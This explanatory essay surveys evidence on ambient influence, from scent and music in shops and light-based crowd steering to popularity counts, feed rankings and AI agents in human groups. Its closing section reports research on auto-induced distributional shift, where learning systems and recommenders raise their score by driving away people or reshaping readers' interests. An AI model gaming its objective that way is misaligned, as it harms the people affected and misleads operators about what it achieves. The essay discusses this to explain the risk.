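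The two scent studies in the meta-analysis have therefore not been retracted, but that is weak reassurance, because whether a paper is retracted can depend as much on its editors as on its data. Darnon and Klein (2019), the editors of a social psychology journal, commissioned an investigation of six of Guéguen's papers, which found errors in all six and recommended retracting two. The editors retracted none and instead issued five expressions of concern, partly because research standards had changed since publication.

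Some smell researchers have stopped relying on Nicolas Guéguen's work. The blog First Nerve, which published *Did Nicolas Guéguen Really Replicate the Cinnabon Effect?* (2019), had earlier praised two of his studies, which reported that perfume and pleasant smells made passers-by more helpful. Its author added warnings to both posts after reading the criticism of his work.

In their meta-analysis, Roschk and colleagues suggest that scent affects intentions more in service settings (r = .342) than in shops (r = .041). The service figure comes from two studies, which appear to be the two that Guéguen co-authored, so restaurant and hotel operators have no good reason to rely on it. The 17 studies from shops give a fairer estimate of the effect of scent, about a quarter lower than the overall average of .054.

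### Why published effects are too large

Published studies can overstate an effect even if every researcher is honest, because journals tend to prefer positive results and researchers often don't write up null ones. Roschk and colleagues checked for this publication bias with the fail-safe N, which estimates how many unseen studies averaging no effect would have to exist before the pooled result stopped being significant. The fail-safe N for scent and intentions was 129, just above the conventional minimum of 115 for 21 studies. For scent and arousal it was 49, well below the required 80, and they advised caution about that result.

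This check is weak because it assumes that the missing studies average zero. If some of them found that scent reduced sales, far fewer would be enough to cancel the result. It also tests only whether the effect would remain significant, so an average effect three times too large can pass. Null results were also less likely to get into this meta-analysis. Only two of its 66 studies were unpublished, and every study had to report enough statistics to calculate an effect. Researchers who find no effect often write "not significant" and leave out the numbers.

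Suppose a scent raises sales by 2%, and 100 shops each test it in a trial with a standard error of 5%, somewhat smaller than in the Canadian bookshop's trial. An estimate is significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means a gain or loss of more than 9.8%. Any significant gain is therefore at least 4.9 times the true effect. On average, about six shops will find a significant gain, and their estimates will average 12%. About one shop will find a significant loss, and the rest will find no significant change.

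If journals published only the six successes, readers would think the scent raised sales by 12%. If they published all six and one in five of the other trials, three-quarters of the published studies would show no significant gain, and the literature would look healthily mixed. But the average published effect would still be 3.9%, about twice the true one. Pooling the published studies doesn't remove this error, because the pool also leaves out the unpublished trials.

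Comparisons with large replications suggest that this happens in practice. UNSW, an Australian university, quotes research that paired 15 meta-analyses with replications of the same effects by many laboratories. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications. Meta-analysis therefore offers less protection than people often assume, though this research doesn't show that scent effects are inflated by the same factor.

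Research on nudges has gone through a similar correction. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by altering the default option, without changing the options or their prices. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022) and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), correcting for that bias, and estimated an effect of d = 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

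Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided having to correct for selective publication by using a full record of trials. *RCTs to Scale* (2022) compares nudges reported in academic journals with 126 trials by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. These trials were included whatever their results. The nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a 33% increase. Those in the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4 points, or 8%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

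Their result is also a reason not to take Maier and colleagues' title too literally, because the nudge units' average effect was small but clearly above zero. A gain of 1.4 points can be worthwhile when a cheap change reaches millions of people. Many of these nudges were letters and emails addressed to individuals, so they are only an analogy for scent in a shop. Nobody has published a similarly complete record of trials of shop atmospheres.

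If the Belgian bookshop's 5% effect shrank in the same proportion as the nudge effects did, about 1.2% would remain. The Canadian shop, testing alone, would have needed more than twenty years to detect an effect that small. A chain of 140 similar shops that switched the scent on and off at random could detect it in about two months, provided that each shop's sales varied independently of the others'.

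## Can crowds in streets, stations and museums be steered by light and displays?

Researchers can measure walking much more precisely than spending. An overhead sensor records which way each person turns, and in a busy corridor it records thousands of these choices in an evening, whereas the Canadian bookshop had 21 customers a day. Experiments on this scale show that a sign can steer a crowd modestly, but the evidence for uneven lighting or moving patterns is much weaker.

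### Arrows at a light festival

The largest experiment is Moving Light, which researchers from Eindhoven University of Technology and Philips Lighting ran with a design studio at the Glow festival in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, in November 2017. About 140,000 visitors walked through it without being told that sensors were tracking them. *A large-scale real-life crowd steering experiment via arrow-like stimuli* (Corbetta, Kroneman and colleagues, 2018) describes a corridor in two halves. In the first half, visitors spent just under a minute beneath an interactive light show, which grouped them into batches. The second half was almost dark, and visitors passed a large obstacle in the middle on the left or the right to reach one of two symmetrical exits.

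Every three minutes, the installation switched at random to one of 18 stimuli, such as an arrow on the front of the obstacle or a difference in lighting between the two sides. The random switching is the experiment's main strength. It largely averaged out differences in weather and crowding, since each arrow stimulus appeared more than 50 times over eight evenings.

For each stimulus, Corbetta and colleagues calculated a steering ratio:

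S = number leaving on the left ÷ total number leaving

The published results cover four stimuli and 37,773 people. With no arrow, or with an arrow pointing both ways, about 51% of visitors went left. An arrow pointing left raised that share by about 6 percentage points, and an arrow pointing right lowered it by about as much.

The paper also gives the result as 27% more people on the side the arrow points to than on the other, because 56 is 27% more than 44. An arrow that turns an even split into 56:44 has changed the route of six people in every hundred. Each moves from one side to the other, so the gap between the sides grows by 12 people. A company selling crowd-steering equipment would probably quote the 27% because it sounds larger.

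The result is unlikely to be due to chance. Visitors do not choose independently, because families stay together and strangers follow each other. But even if every ten visitors counted as only one independent choice, the 12-point difference between the left and right arrows would still be about five standard errors.

The arrow worked best on people who had to turn anyway. Among those who entered in the middle of the corridor, facing the obstacle, 63% went left when the arrow pointed left and 37% when it pointed right, a shift of 13 points from an even split in each case. People who entered near a side wall had a clear way out ahead and almost never crossed over to follow the arrow.

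These results show that an automated display can steer a crowd, but they do not show influence below awareness in any sense, because visitors could see the arrow and knew what arrows are for. An arrow is also directed at the people who see it, so it is closer to a message than to ambient influence.

### Uneven lighting

The lighting stimuli in Moving Light would be a better test than the arrows, because a visitor may not realise that one side is brighter for a reason. Alessandro Corbetta and Federico Toschi wrote in the Intelligent Lighting Institute's *ILI Magazine 2018* (2018) that uneven lighting had steered visitors about as well as the arrows. They called this unexpected, gave no figures and said they were still analysing the data. Studio Philip Ross' project page, *Moving Light*, describes a fuller paper on the effect of light as in progress. That paper does not seem to have appeared,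 so the claim is still preliminary, and it comes from a team that included staff of a lighting company.

Later field experiments provide little evidence that light steers people as well as arrows do. In the most thorough of them, *Do light-based nudges influence pedestrian exit choice?* (2026), van Beek, Feng and colleagues varied the brightness and colour of the lights at two neighbouring exits of a university building in Delft. They changed the settings three times a day and recorded 67,737 people leaving, including during long periods of normal lighting before and after the tests.

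Between 67% and 72% of people used exit A under every lighting setting, and an overall test found no significant difference between the settings. When exit B was dark, 72% used exit A, and when exit A was dark, 69% still did. The share varied almost as much when both exits had normal lighting, from 68% during the tests to 72% in the weeks afterwards, so something other than the lighting caused that change.

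Van Beek and colleagues also fitted statistical models that allowed for where people came from, the time of day and how many others were leaving. Some settings had effects in these models, but several were in the wrong direction. For example, fewer people chose exit A when it was extra bright than when it was normally lit. The researchers had also copied observations at random to enlarge the smaller groups, which makes results look more certain than they are.

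In the models, the side people came from had the most effect on which exit they used. For a person walking alone at noon under normal lighting, the estimated chance of using exit A was 92% when coming from the side nearest to it, 64% from the middle and 18% from the far side. Many people were also heading to a bicycle park they used every day. Visitors to an unfamiliar building might pay more attention to the lighting.

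Van Beek and colleagues summarise two other field studies. In one, by Feliciani and colleagues (2024), extra lighting changed the use of a door by 2% to 10%. The other, a 2021 master's thesis by Buikstra, tested differences in brightness at an Eindhoven light festival and had mixed results. In *Studying the impact of lighting on the pedestrian route choice* (2024), the Delft group had reported strong effects of coloured light in a virtual maze. But people in a maze are looking for clues about where to go, unlike students leaving a lecture.

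Other people also influence which way a person walks. *Fluctuations in pedestrian dynamics routing choices* (Gabbana, Toschi and colleagues, 2022) tracked about 100,000 people at the 2019 Glow festival as they passed a large pillar, with a straight path on one side and a slightly longer, curved detour on the other. When fewer than ten people were there, about 95% took the straight path. More people used the detour as the crowd grew. But even with 20 people present, the detour was empty about a tenth of the time, although people who took it could walk faster. The researchers think that people were sometimes following those in front. If so, a stimulus that redirects a few people could also redirect those who follow them, but it could fail completely if the first few ignore it.

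### Moving patterns in a museum

A group in Japan has tried to influence where people walk within a corridor rather than which exit they choose. The method uses the illusion that can make passengers in a stationary train feel they are moving when the train at the next platform starts to move. Large moving images can also make people sway or lean in the direction of the motion, and someone who does this while walking may drift sideways.

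*Visual-Motion-Induced Modulation of Pedestrian Trajectories Using Spatially Distributed Multi-Display Signage* (Mikawa, Fukiage and colleagues, September 2026) reports two tests of whether moving patterns on ordinary display screens can steer pedestrians. In the laboratory, 16 people walked one at a time between two rows of screens showing patterns that moved left, moved right or stayed still. Their paths differed significantly between left and right motion, in the expected direction. Another 14 people saw a version with a smaller moving area, which left room for an advertisement, and the direction of motion had no significant effect on their paths. With so few people, the second test could have missed a small effect.

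The researchers then put the full-screen version in a free area of Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, where a notice explained the experiment and visitors could take another route. The patterns moved right on one public holiday, when 1,369 people passed, and left on the next, when 1,555 passed. People walked an average of 6.4 cm further to the left on the second day. The difference was largest, at 13.1 cm, just before the first screens.

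Both figures are differences between opposite directions of motion. If the two directions worked equally well, each moved people half as far, or about 3 cm on average. Mikawa and colleagues consider even 13 cm too little for practical crowd control.

A more basic problem with the museum test is that its statistics treat well over a thousand ten-second periods as separate observations, although the direction changed only once. Anything else that differed between the two days, such as how many families came or where a queue formed, could have produced the same difference of a few centimetres. The test also had no days with still screens, because the museum wanted displays that visitors would enjoy.

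Some visitors also noticed the influence. Several said afterwards that they had tried not to be "swept away" by the motion or had deliberately kept to a line on the floor, which may have reduced the effect.

Mikawa, Fukiage and colleagues (2026) followed in November with a larger study, *Comparing Visual Motion Patterns for Pedestrian Guidance with Multi-Display Signage*, which recorded 18,402 passages over 25 days at the same museum. The more informative part lasted 16 days, and its analysis allowed for differences between days. Positions under left and right motion again differed by 6.4 cm, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 11.1 cm. This makes the September result more believable, although both results come from the same team and building.

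The follow-up also included days when the screens showed only advertisements, and none of the moving patterns had a significantly different effect from these. This is compatible with the difference found between left and right motion, because that comparison adds together two opposite shifts, while comparing either pattern with advertisements measures only one. There were also only two days of plain advertisements. The patterns had no significant effect on which side people chose when they passed each other. Signs that told people to keep left or right seemed to work better, though the researchers did not test that difference.

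The follow-up did not establish whether the version with room for an advertisement works. In one layout, people walked several centimetres further in the direction of motion with that version than with the full-screen one, but each version ran for only one day at each screen spacing. In the other layout, the two versions did not differ significantly.

### Atmosphere in a nightlife street

Stratumseind, a street in Eindhoven, has more than 50 bars along 250 metres and draws up to 20,000 people on a busy day. It has around 400 violent incidents a year, according to *City Lab Eindhoven*, an account by CLICKNL, a Dutch network for the creative industries. The city made the street a "living lab" with sensors, cameras and microphones, and tried using light and scent to reduce aggression.

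The main research project on light was De-escalate, whose partners included the university, the city and Philips. According to its project page, TU/e's *DE-ESCALATE*, the aim was to defuse aggression with changing light, and a psychiatric care facility was a second test site. Two doctoral researchers did much of the work, Anne Schietecat in the laboratory and Indre Kalinauskaite in the street.

In the laboratory experiments, what people associated with light depended on the context. The two researchers explained in the magazine of the Intelligent Lighting Institute that people could link brightness with aggression when the task drew attention to activity, such as fast versus slow, but with calm when the task was about good and bad. A city therefore couldn't use these results to choose a light setting that would reliably calm a crowd.

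Aggression proved hard to measure in the street, so Kalinauskaite concentrated instead on atmosphere, which police and bar staff say turns bad before fights start. According to *Home Stretch*, an article in the university's magazine Cursor, observers spent several nights a week there during two six-month studies. Their ratings agreed with each other and correctly predicted when most trouble happened, around one in the morning.

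The final study found a small but significant improvement in the ratings under slightly warmer street lighting. Kalinauskaite conceded that this was not "rock solid evidence", and the researchers called their conclusions preliminary because they were still developing the rating method while they changed the lights. The observers stood under the same lamps as the crowd, so the light may have improved their mood rather than the crowd's. None of these accounts reports that the lighting reduced aggression.

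### Blue lights at railway stations

Some Japanese railway companies have installed blue lights on station platforms to try to prevent suicides. Matsubayashi, Sawada and Ueda (2013) studied about a decade of data from 71 stations of one company, 11 of which had received the lights. They compared the stations before and after installation and estimated that the lights were associated with an 84% fall in suicides.

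The 95% confidence interval ran from 14% to 97%, so the data fit anything from a small reduction to the near-elimination of suicides at those stations. An interval this wide is typical when only one or two events occur after a change, in which case one more suicide would have changed the estimate a great deal. The company also did not choose the stations at random. If it chose those with an unusually bad recent record, suicides there would probably have fallen even without the lights.

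In 2014, Ichikawa and colleagues pointed out that the interval was wide. They also noted that platform lights can only make a difference after dark, and that only a small share of Japan's railway suicide attempts happen in stations at night. Even a large effect on platforms would therefore prevent far fewer deaths overall than the 84% suggests. The lights may help, but this study cannot show by how much.

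### Street lighting and crime

The evidence on ordinary street lighting is stronger. *Street lighting* (2015), a summary by the College of Policing, a British police body, relies mainly on a 2008 review of 13 studies in Britain and the United States. In those studies, crime fell by an average of 21% in areas with improved lighting, relative to comparison areas.

The four street lighting studies that counted only night-time crime found no effect, while the nine that counted crime by day and night found a reduction. If brighter streets deter offenders by making them easier to see, the effect should be largest at night. The College suggests that new lights may instead show residents that someone is investing in the area, which could make them take more care of it. The pattern could also be a difference between countries, because all four night-only studies were American and none of the British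 studies separated day from night. Overall, crime fell by 38% in the British studies, compared with 7% in the American ones.

A randomised trial in New York has since provided better evidence. Chalfin and colleagues (2022) studied nearly 80 public housing developments. The city chose about half of them at random to receive temporary lighting towers for six months in 2016. After allowing for crime that might have moved elsewhere, the researchers estimated that the lights cut serious outdoor crime at night by at least 36%. The reduction in all serious crime was only about 4%, because most serious crime happens indoors or by day.

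The New York result contradicts the older finding that lighting does nothing at night, and it is more reliable because the trial used random selection. But the trial doesn't show that light changes people's behaviour without their noticing. The towers were extremely bright, and anyone considering a robbery beneath one could work out that witnesses would see it.

### Movement, mood and crime compared

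The largest effect was on crime. Outdoor crime at night in New York fell by at least 36%, while the arrow reduced the share of visitors using the other exit from 50% to 44%, a relative reduction of 12%. Both results come from randomised experiments, and in both people could see the stimulus and understand what it implied.

Less obvious stimuli have smaller or less certain effects on movement. Lighting changed door use by up to 10% in one field study but made no clear difference in the largest one. Moving patterns probably shift people by a few centimetres. The evidence on mood is weaker still. It consists of observers' ratings from one street, and nobody has shown that a better rating leads to fewer fights.

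These outcomes also differ in how quickly an operator could learn whether a change had worked. About 50 people a minute passed through Moving Light. If they had all chosen independently, the team would have needed about 45 minutes, split between arrow and no arrow, for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point shift. If so many people followed others or moved in family groups that ten people were only as informative as one, the team would have needed between seven and eight hours. Stratumseind has about 400 violent incidents a year, so a year-long trial that switched the lighting on and off could reliably detect only a fall of about a quarter or more.

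## Can a group be steered by changing what everyone sees online?

A website can count what its visitors do and show the count to later visitors, so each person's behaviour becomes part of the surroundings for those who follow. Experiments show that displaying these counts can change which songs or comments succeed, but the size of the effect varies a lot between sites.

### Shared displays and personal feeds

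Popularity counts are shared surroundings, because everyone who looks at a song sees the same number of downloads. Default orders and trending lists are also shared if the site shows the same ones to everyone. A less obvious example is the mix of participants in a discussion group. Everyone in the group meets the same members, so an operator who adds AI agents changes the surroundings for all of them.

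A personalised feed selects and orders posts for each user. Two people who open the "For you" feed on X at the same moment see different lists, so the feed's influence is targeted, even if the same algorithm produces both lists.

Many sites combine personal feeds with shared rankings. On Reddit, each registered user has a front page drawn from the communities they follow, as Glenski and Weninger explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). But votes from all users determine a post's score, which helps determine how high the post ranks within its community.

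### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, the classic experiment on shared counts. The researchers offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

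The researchers randomly assigned the people who saw download counts to eight "worlds". Each world's counts started at zero and included only downloads made in that world. If the counts had no influence, each song's share of downloads would have differed between worlds only by chance.

The shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. In all eight worlds, downloads were also more concentrated on a few hits than in that group. The songs that people liked best without counts still rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

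Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement, so a song's position could not explain its success. In the second, the site listed the songs from most to least downloaded, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. Part of that increase may have come from position, since people tend to start at the top of a list.

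The counts in these experiments were true, and nobody was trying to promote a particular song. Music Lab therefore shows that a shared display can change which songs succeed, but not that an operator could pick the winner. The outcomes were also unpredictable, which would make picking one harder.

### One false vote

In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tried to push vote counts up or down by giving randomly chosen new comments on a news site a false upvote or downvote. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments.

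MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and that such comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5 readers in 100 would normally upvote a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after a false upvote. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site ordered comments only by time. The false vote therefore did not move a comment up the page, so the displayed score must have caused the increase.

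A false upvote might work by attracting people who upvote most things, or by making the same people more favourable. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could distinguish between these explanations because it observed the same users repeatedly. The team found little sign that false votes attracted a different kind of voter, but users did give a higher proportion of upvotes, so changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

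False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them. False upvotes had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested that false upvotes and downvotes might have had different effects because users of that site generally tended to upvote.

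A similar experiment on Reddit had mixed results. In 2013 and 2014, Glenski and Weninger randomly upvoted or downvoted new posts and comments, using about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments. A false upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% but did not significantly raise the score of comments, which the earlier experiment had tested. False downvotes lowered the scores of posts by 5% and comments by 37%, so Reddit's users did not fully correct them.

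False upvotes had a smaller effect on Reddit, even though they ought to have a larger one there. Reddit ranks by score, so a false vote changes an item's position as well as its score. One early vote can clearly influence later ones, but the 25% figure comes from one site and shouldn't be used to predict the effect on others.

### How a small change grows

Suppose a comment has a score of 1 and a false vote makes it 2. A reader who is unsure about the comment takes the score as a sign that others found it good, and upvotes it. The score is now two points higher than it would have been, so the next reader sees a stronger signal. On a site that sorts by score, the comment also moves up and more people read it. The later votes are real, so deleting the false one doesn't remove them.

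A simple model shows how much this depends on imitation and timing. Two equally good songs, A and B, have one download each, and the site adds a false download to A. A thousand visitors then download one song each. Some of them copy, which means that they choose a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The others toss a coin. If c is the proportion who copy and N is the total number of downloads so far, then on average:

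A's lead after the next visitor = A's current lead × (1 + c/N)

Visitors who toss a coin add nothing to A's lead on average, while those who copy add to it in proportion to the lead's share of total downloads. The table shows A's average lead after the thousand visitors, including the false download.

| Visitors who copy | False download added when each song has 1 | False download added when each song has 50 |
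|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 19 | 3 |
| All | 334 | 11 |

A lead of 19 is 19 times the original change but still less than 2% of all downloads. Individual results also vary a lot around the average because of luck. Even if everyone copies and the false download comes at the start, B finishes ahead about a quarter of the time, because a few early downloads of B can grow into a lead in the same way.

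Music in a shop has no such multiplier, because the next customer hears the same playlist whether or not the last one bought anything. The effect on a thousand customers is therefore about a thousand times the average effect on one. When the music stops, no inflated count remains to influence later customers. Customers do see each other, and some may follow the crowd, as pedestrians seem to, but no experiment has shown that imitation amplifies a small effect of music.

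### Position on a shared list

An upvote can also affect people who ignore the score, by making an item easier to find. In 2022, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The experiment, reported in *Good Question!* (2026), involved 22,856 users. Upvoted questions ranked higher and were more likely to get an answer from somebody else.

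Within four weeks, 18.4% of the people who had asked those questions had also answered another user's question, compared with 16.3% of those whose questions got no experimental vote. A second upvote had no additional effect. Wachs and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the increase to the extra visibility, which brought people answers and seems to have made them more willing to help others.

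In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how a post's position affects whether people choose to read it. They showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's "popular" list, the default page for visitors who haven't logged in, and rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Each person chose up to three posts to read from each of three lists. Participants picked the top post about 36% of the time and a post in the lower half about 23% of the time. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that being in the lower half reduced a post's odds of selection by about 40%.

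Only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices, and Chan and colleagues conclude that rank influences people without their awareness. But as in the stockings study, participants may have chosen by content and stopped reading once they had found three interesting posts.

Showing the numbers of upvotes and comments made no significant difference to the odds of selecting a post, which seems to conflict with Music Lab. But all ten posts were already on a list of popular posts, so a high count gave people little new information. The estimate was also imprecise, ranging from 23% lower odds to 63% higher.

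### AI agents as members of the group

An operator can also change who takes part. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this with groups of 24 in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (September 2026). In each of 40 rounds, every member described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw a randomly chosen partner's description. Software scored how similar the two sentences were in meaning, and people earned more for a closer match. Each group contained 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 AI agents (up to 75% of members).

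By the last round, the average similarity between members' descriptions was 0.70 in the all-human group, 0.75 with three agents, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with twelve and 0.73 with eighteen. Chen and colleagues interpret this as three stages: a few agents help people to agree, a moderate number disrupt agreement, and a large majority restore it on the agents' terms. With three agents the group settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and with eighteen on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

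Part of this shift comes from the number of agents in the group. In the group with eighteen agents, more than half of all possible pairs consist of two agents, and only 5% consist of two people. The agents' descriptions resembled each other from the start, so the group would have scored highly even if its six human members had ignored them. But in the groups with eight or more agents, people also moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape, and they moved further than the agents moved towards theirs.

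The study seems to have run only one group at each share, since the numbers of people add up to exactly that. Music Lab showed that groups that start out the same can end up in different places by chance when their members imitate each other, so one group per share isn't enough to tell how much of the difference is chance. The other results need repeating, but the drop with eight agents has more support, because two further groups with eight agents, instructed to behave slightly differently, agreed no better.

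It is unclear whether people could tell which members were AI, because the study does not report how often they guessed correctly. They knew that agents might be present, but not how many, and afterwards they judged whether their partners in nine of the exchanges had been human. In groups where agents made up a minority or half of the group, people said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group with eighteen agents, but that group included only six people.

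This is a borderline case of ambient influence because the shared setting is the number of agents, but each agent also sends its partner a sentence. People had a financial reason to match their partners, so the results may not apply to political opinions or purchases.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, October 2026) reports a simulation of 50,000 discussions of controversial statements. Language models played all the participants and the AI assistants they consulted. Neutral assistants changed opinions more in groups of similar participants than in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider present this as a hypothesis to test on real groups.

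Simulated people may be especially unreliable for studying imitation. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the false-upvote effect with twelve simulated readers. All twelve upvoted the comment whatever its starting score, so the false vote could make no difference.

### Experiments on feeds

Most of the recent field experiments on ranking have changed personal feeds. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* compared personal and shared rankings in an online experiment with 1,000 Americans. Participants stated their beliefs on six topics, saw short feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. A ranking personalised by political side left beliefs more polarised and less accurate than any other ranking tested. A shared ranking that favoured posts approved by both liberals and conservatives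 increased agreement in some cases. A different group had rated the posts beforehand, so participants could not amplify any effect by influencing each other.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its personalised feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the personalised one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers think this difference arose partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If so, a feed's ranking can keep affecting users after it is removed, even if they don't imitate each other.

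*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which ran for six months around the 2024 American election. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed is less hostile than one with a normal feed about 50.8% of the time. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

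Both field experiments, like Facebook's experiment on emotion, changed the feeds of scattered individuals while the rest of each platform stayed the same. These experiments measure how a different feed affects one user, but provide little evidence about what would happen if everyone's surroundings changed at once. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. To test that, researchers would need to assign whole communities to different rankings, as Music Lab did with its worlds.

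## What does a system that learns add to a fixed design?

A closed-loop system keeps testing its settings and favouring the better ones, so it can adapt when the season or the crowd changes what works. A large operator can use such a system to profit from effects that a single shop could never find, but learning cannot create an effect where none exists.

### Choosing between two playlists

Computer scientists call the central difficulty the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandits", an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and on each turn can play the one that has paid best so far or try another, which could pay more or less.

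Suppose a shop takes about £2,000 a day, and playlist B truly brings in 1% more than playlist A, or £20 a day. Suppose also that daily takings have a standard deviation of 20% (£400), roughly as they did in the Canadian bookshop. The shop would have to alternate the playlists for about 34 years to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

An operator doesn't need that much certainty, because choosing the wrong playlist costs only £20 a day. The table shows how often the better playlist would be ahead after trials of different sizes, with each playlist playing half the time.

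| Trial | Chance that the better playlist is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 shop for 30 days | 55% |
| 1 shop for a year | 68% |
| 100 shops for 30 days | 91% |
| 1,000 shops for 30 days | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that each shop alternates the playlists at random on its own schedule. If all the shops switched together, as the Swiss department stores did, a thousand of them would provide much less information.

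A bandit algorithm shifts towards the better playlist during the trial instead of waiting for the end. One common rule, Thompson sampling, plays each playlist with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the better one. If the system started with no information about either playlist, and B is 1% ahead after 100 days of each, the chance that B is better is about 64%. The system therefore plays B on about 64% of the next few days, and this share moves towards 100% as evidence for B builds up.

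After a year of testing, a single shop that played whichever playlist was ahead would gain less than £4 a day over choosing at random. A chain of 1,000 such shops would gain about £10,000 a day after a month of testing, and could get nearly all of this from an ordinary one-off test. The bandit algorithm spends fewer days on the worse playlist and can detect if B later stops working.

### Settings for different crowds

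Learning adds more when the best setting depends on the situation. Suppose lively music raises sales by 2% when the shop is crowded and lowers them by 2% when it is quiet, and the shop makes half its sales in each condition. A test that compares whole days would show no effect. A system that also records how full the shop is could learn to play lively music only in crowded hours, which would raise total sales by 1%.

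A manager could get much of the same gain from a timetable if the crowds always came on Saturday afternoons. A learning system does better only when crowds are less predictable. Its extra detail also makes its estimates less precise. If it distinguishes ten situations, each has about a tenth of the data, and the margin of error in each is about three times as large.

The same problem limits the search for combinations. Five playlists, four lighting schemes, three scents and four window displays make 240 combinations. In a year, one shop could try each for only a day and a half, whereas 1,000 shops could give each about 1,500 shop-days. An engineer can reduce the work by assuming that the effects add up, which leaves 16 options to assess. The system would then miss elements that work only in combination, such as slow tempo and a minor key in the Swiss department stores.

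It follows from the arithmetic that a chain with enough data could find a profitable combination, if one exists, that nobody designed or can explain. The experiments on music and scent give little reason to expect a large gain from such a combination.

### When there is nothing to find

Even if no setting has any effect, the system will find an apparent winner. Suppose one shop tries 20 playlists for 18 days each, and none makes a difference. With the same day-to-day variation as before, sales under the luckiest playlist will be about 9% above average. A vendor could honestly report a 9% rise in sales from "the playlist our AI selected", although playing it for another 18 days would, on average, produce no rise.

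This is the same error that inflates published research, except that here the system selects the lucky results. To avoid it, the operator has to retest the winner on new data, ideally against a holdout of shops kept at neutral settings.

Seasons can also mislead a learning system. If playlist B happens to be ahead in November, the system will play it more in December, when takings are higher anyway. A simple comparison of average takings would then wrongly attribute the Christmas increase to B. Favouring B may not reduce sales, but the operator pays for a useless system and believes it works.

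### Steering that nobody intended

A system can also improve its score by changing who is there to be measured. Suppose a town has a system choose music to keep a square calm and rewards it for fewer incidents. On a typical evening, 900 adults cause nine incidents and 100 teenagers cause five. The system finds music that drives away 80 of the teenagers, and incidents fall from 14 to 10, a 29% improvement. But nobody is any calmer, and the teenagers who left may be causing the other four incidents elsewhere.

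*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this kind of change. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. It can alter who is present, as in the square, or how the same people respond, as when a news site makes its readers more interested in the stories it shows them. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

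A system that judges each setting only by the same day's takings can't credit a setting with benefits that arrive months later. So even if changing the customers would be profitable, the system doesn't learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive, and they showed that an apparently harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly chose between two moves. One move earned it half a point more in the current round but lowered its reward in the next round by a full point. The program was meant to maximise only the current round's reward, and with ordinary training it learned to take the half point, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs learned to give up the half point for the later gain, although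 the researchers had not changed the reward.

A retail chain could make the same change without noticing. Each shop's system might use only daily takings, but head office might copy the settings of its best-performing shops to the worst ones every quarter. That copying would favour systems that happened to attract bigger spenders or drive away people who only browse, even if nobody asked for either.

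Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommenders whose choices affected readers' interests and whether readers came back. Copying the best performers made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The audience usually ended up as a single type of reader. Because the researchers built readers' reactions into the simulation, it doesn't show how real readers behave. Copying also increased the change only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed their audience less with copying than without it.

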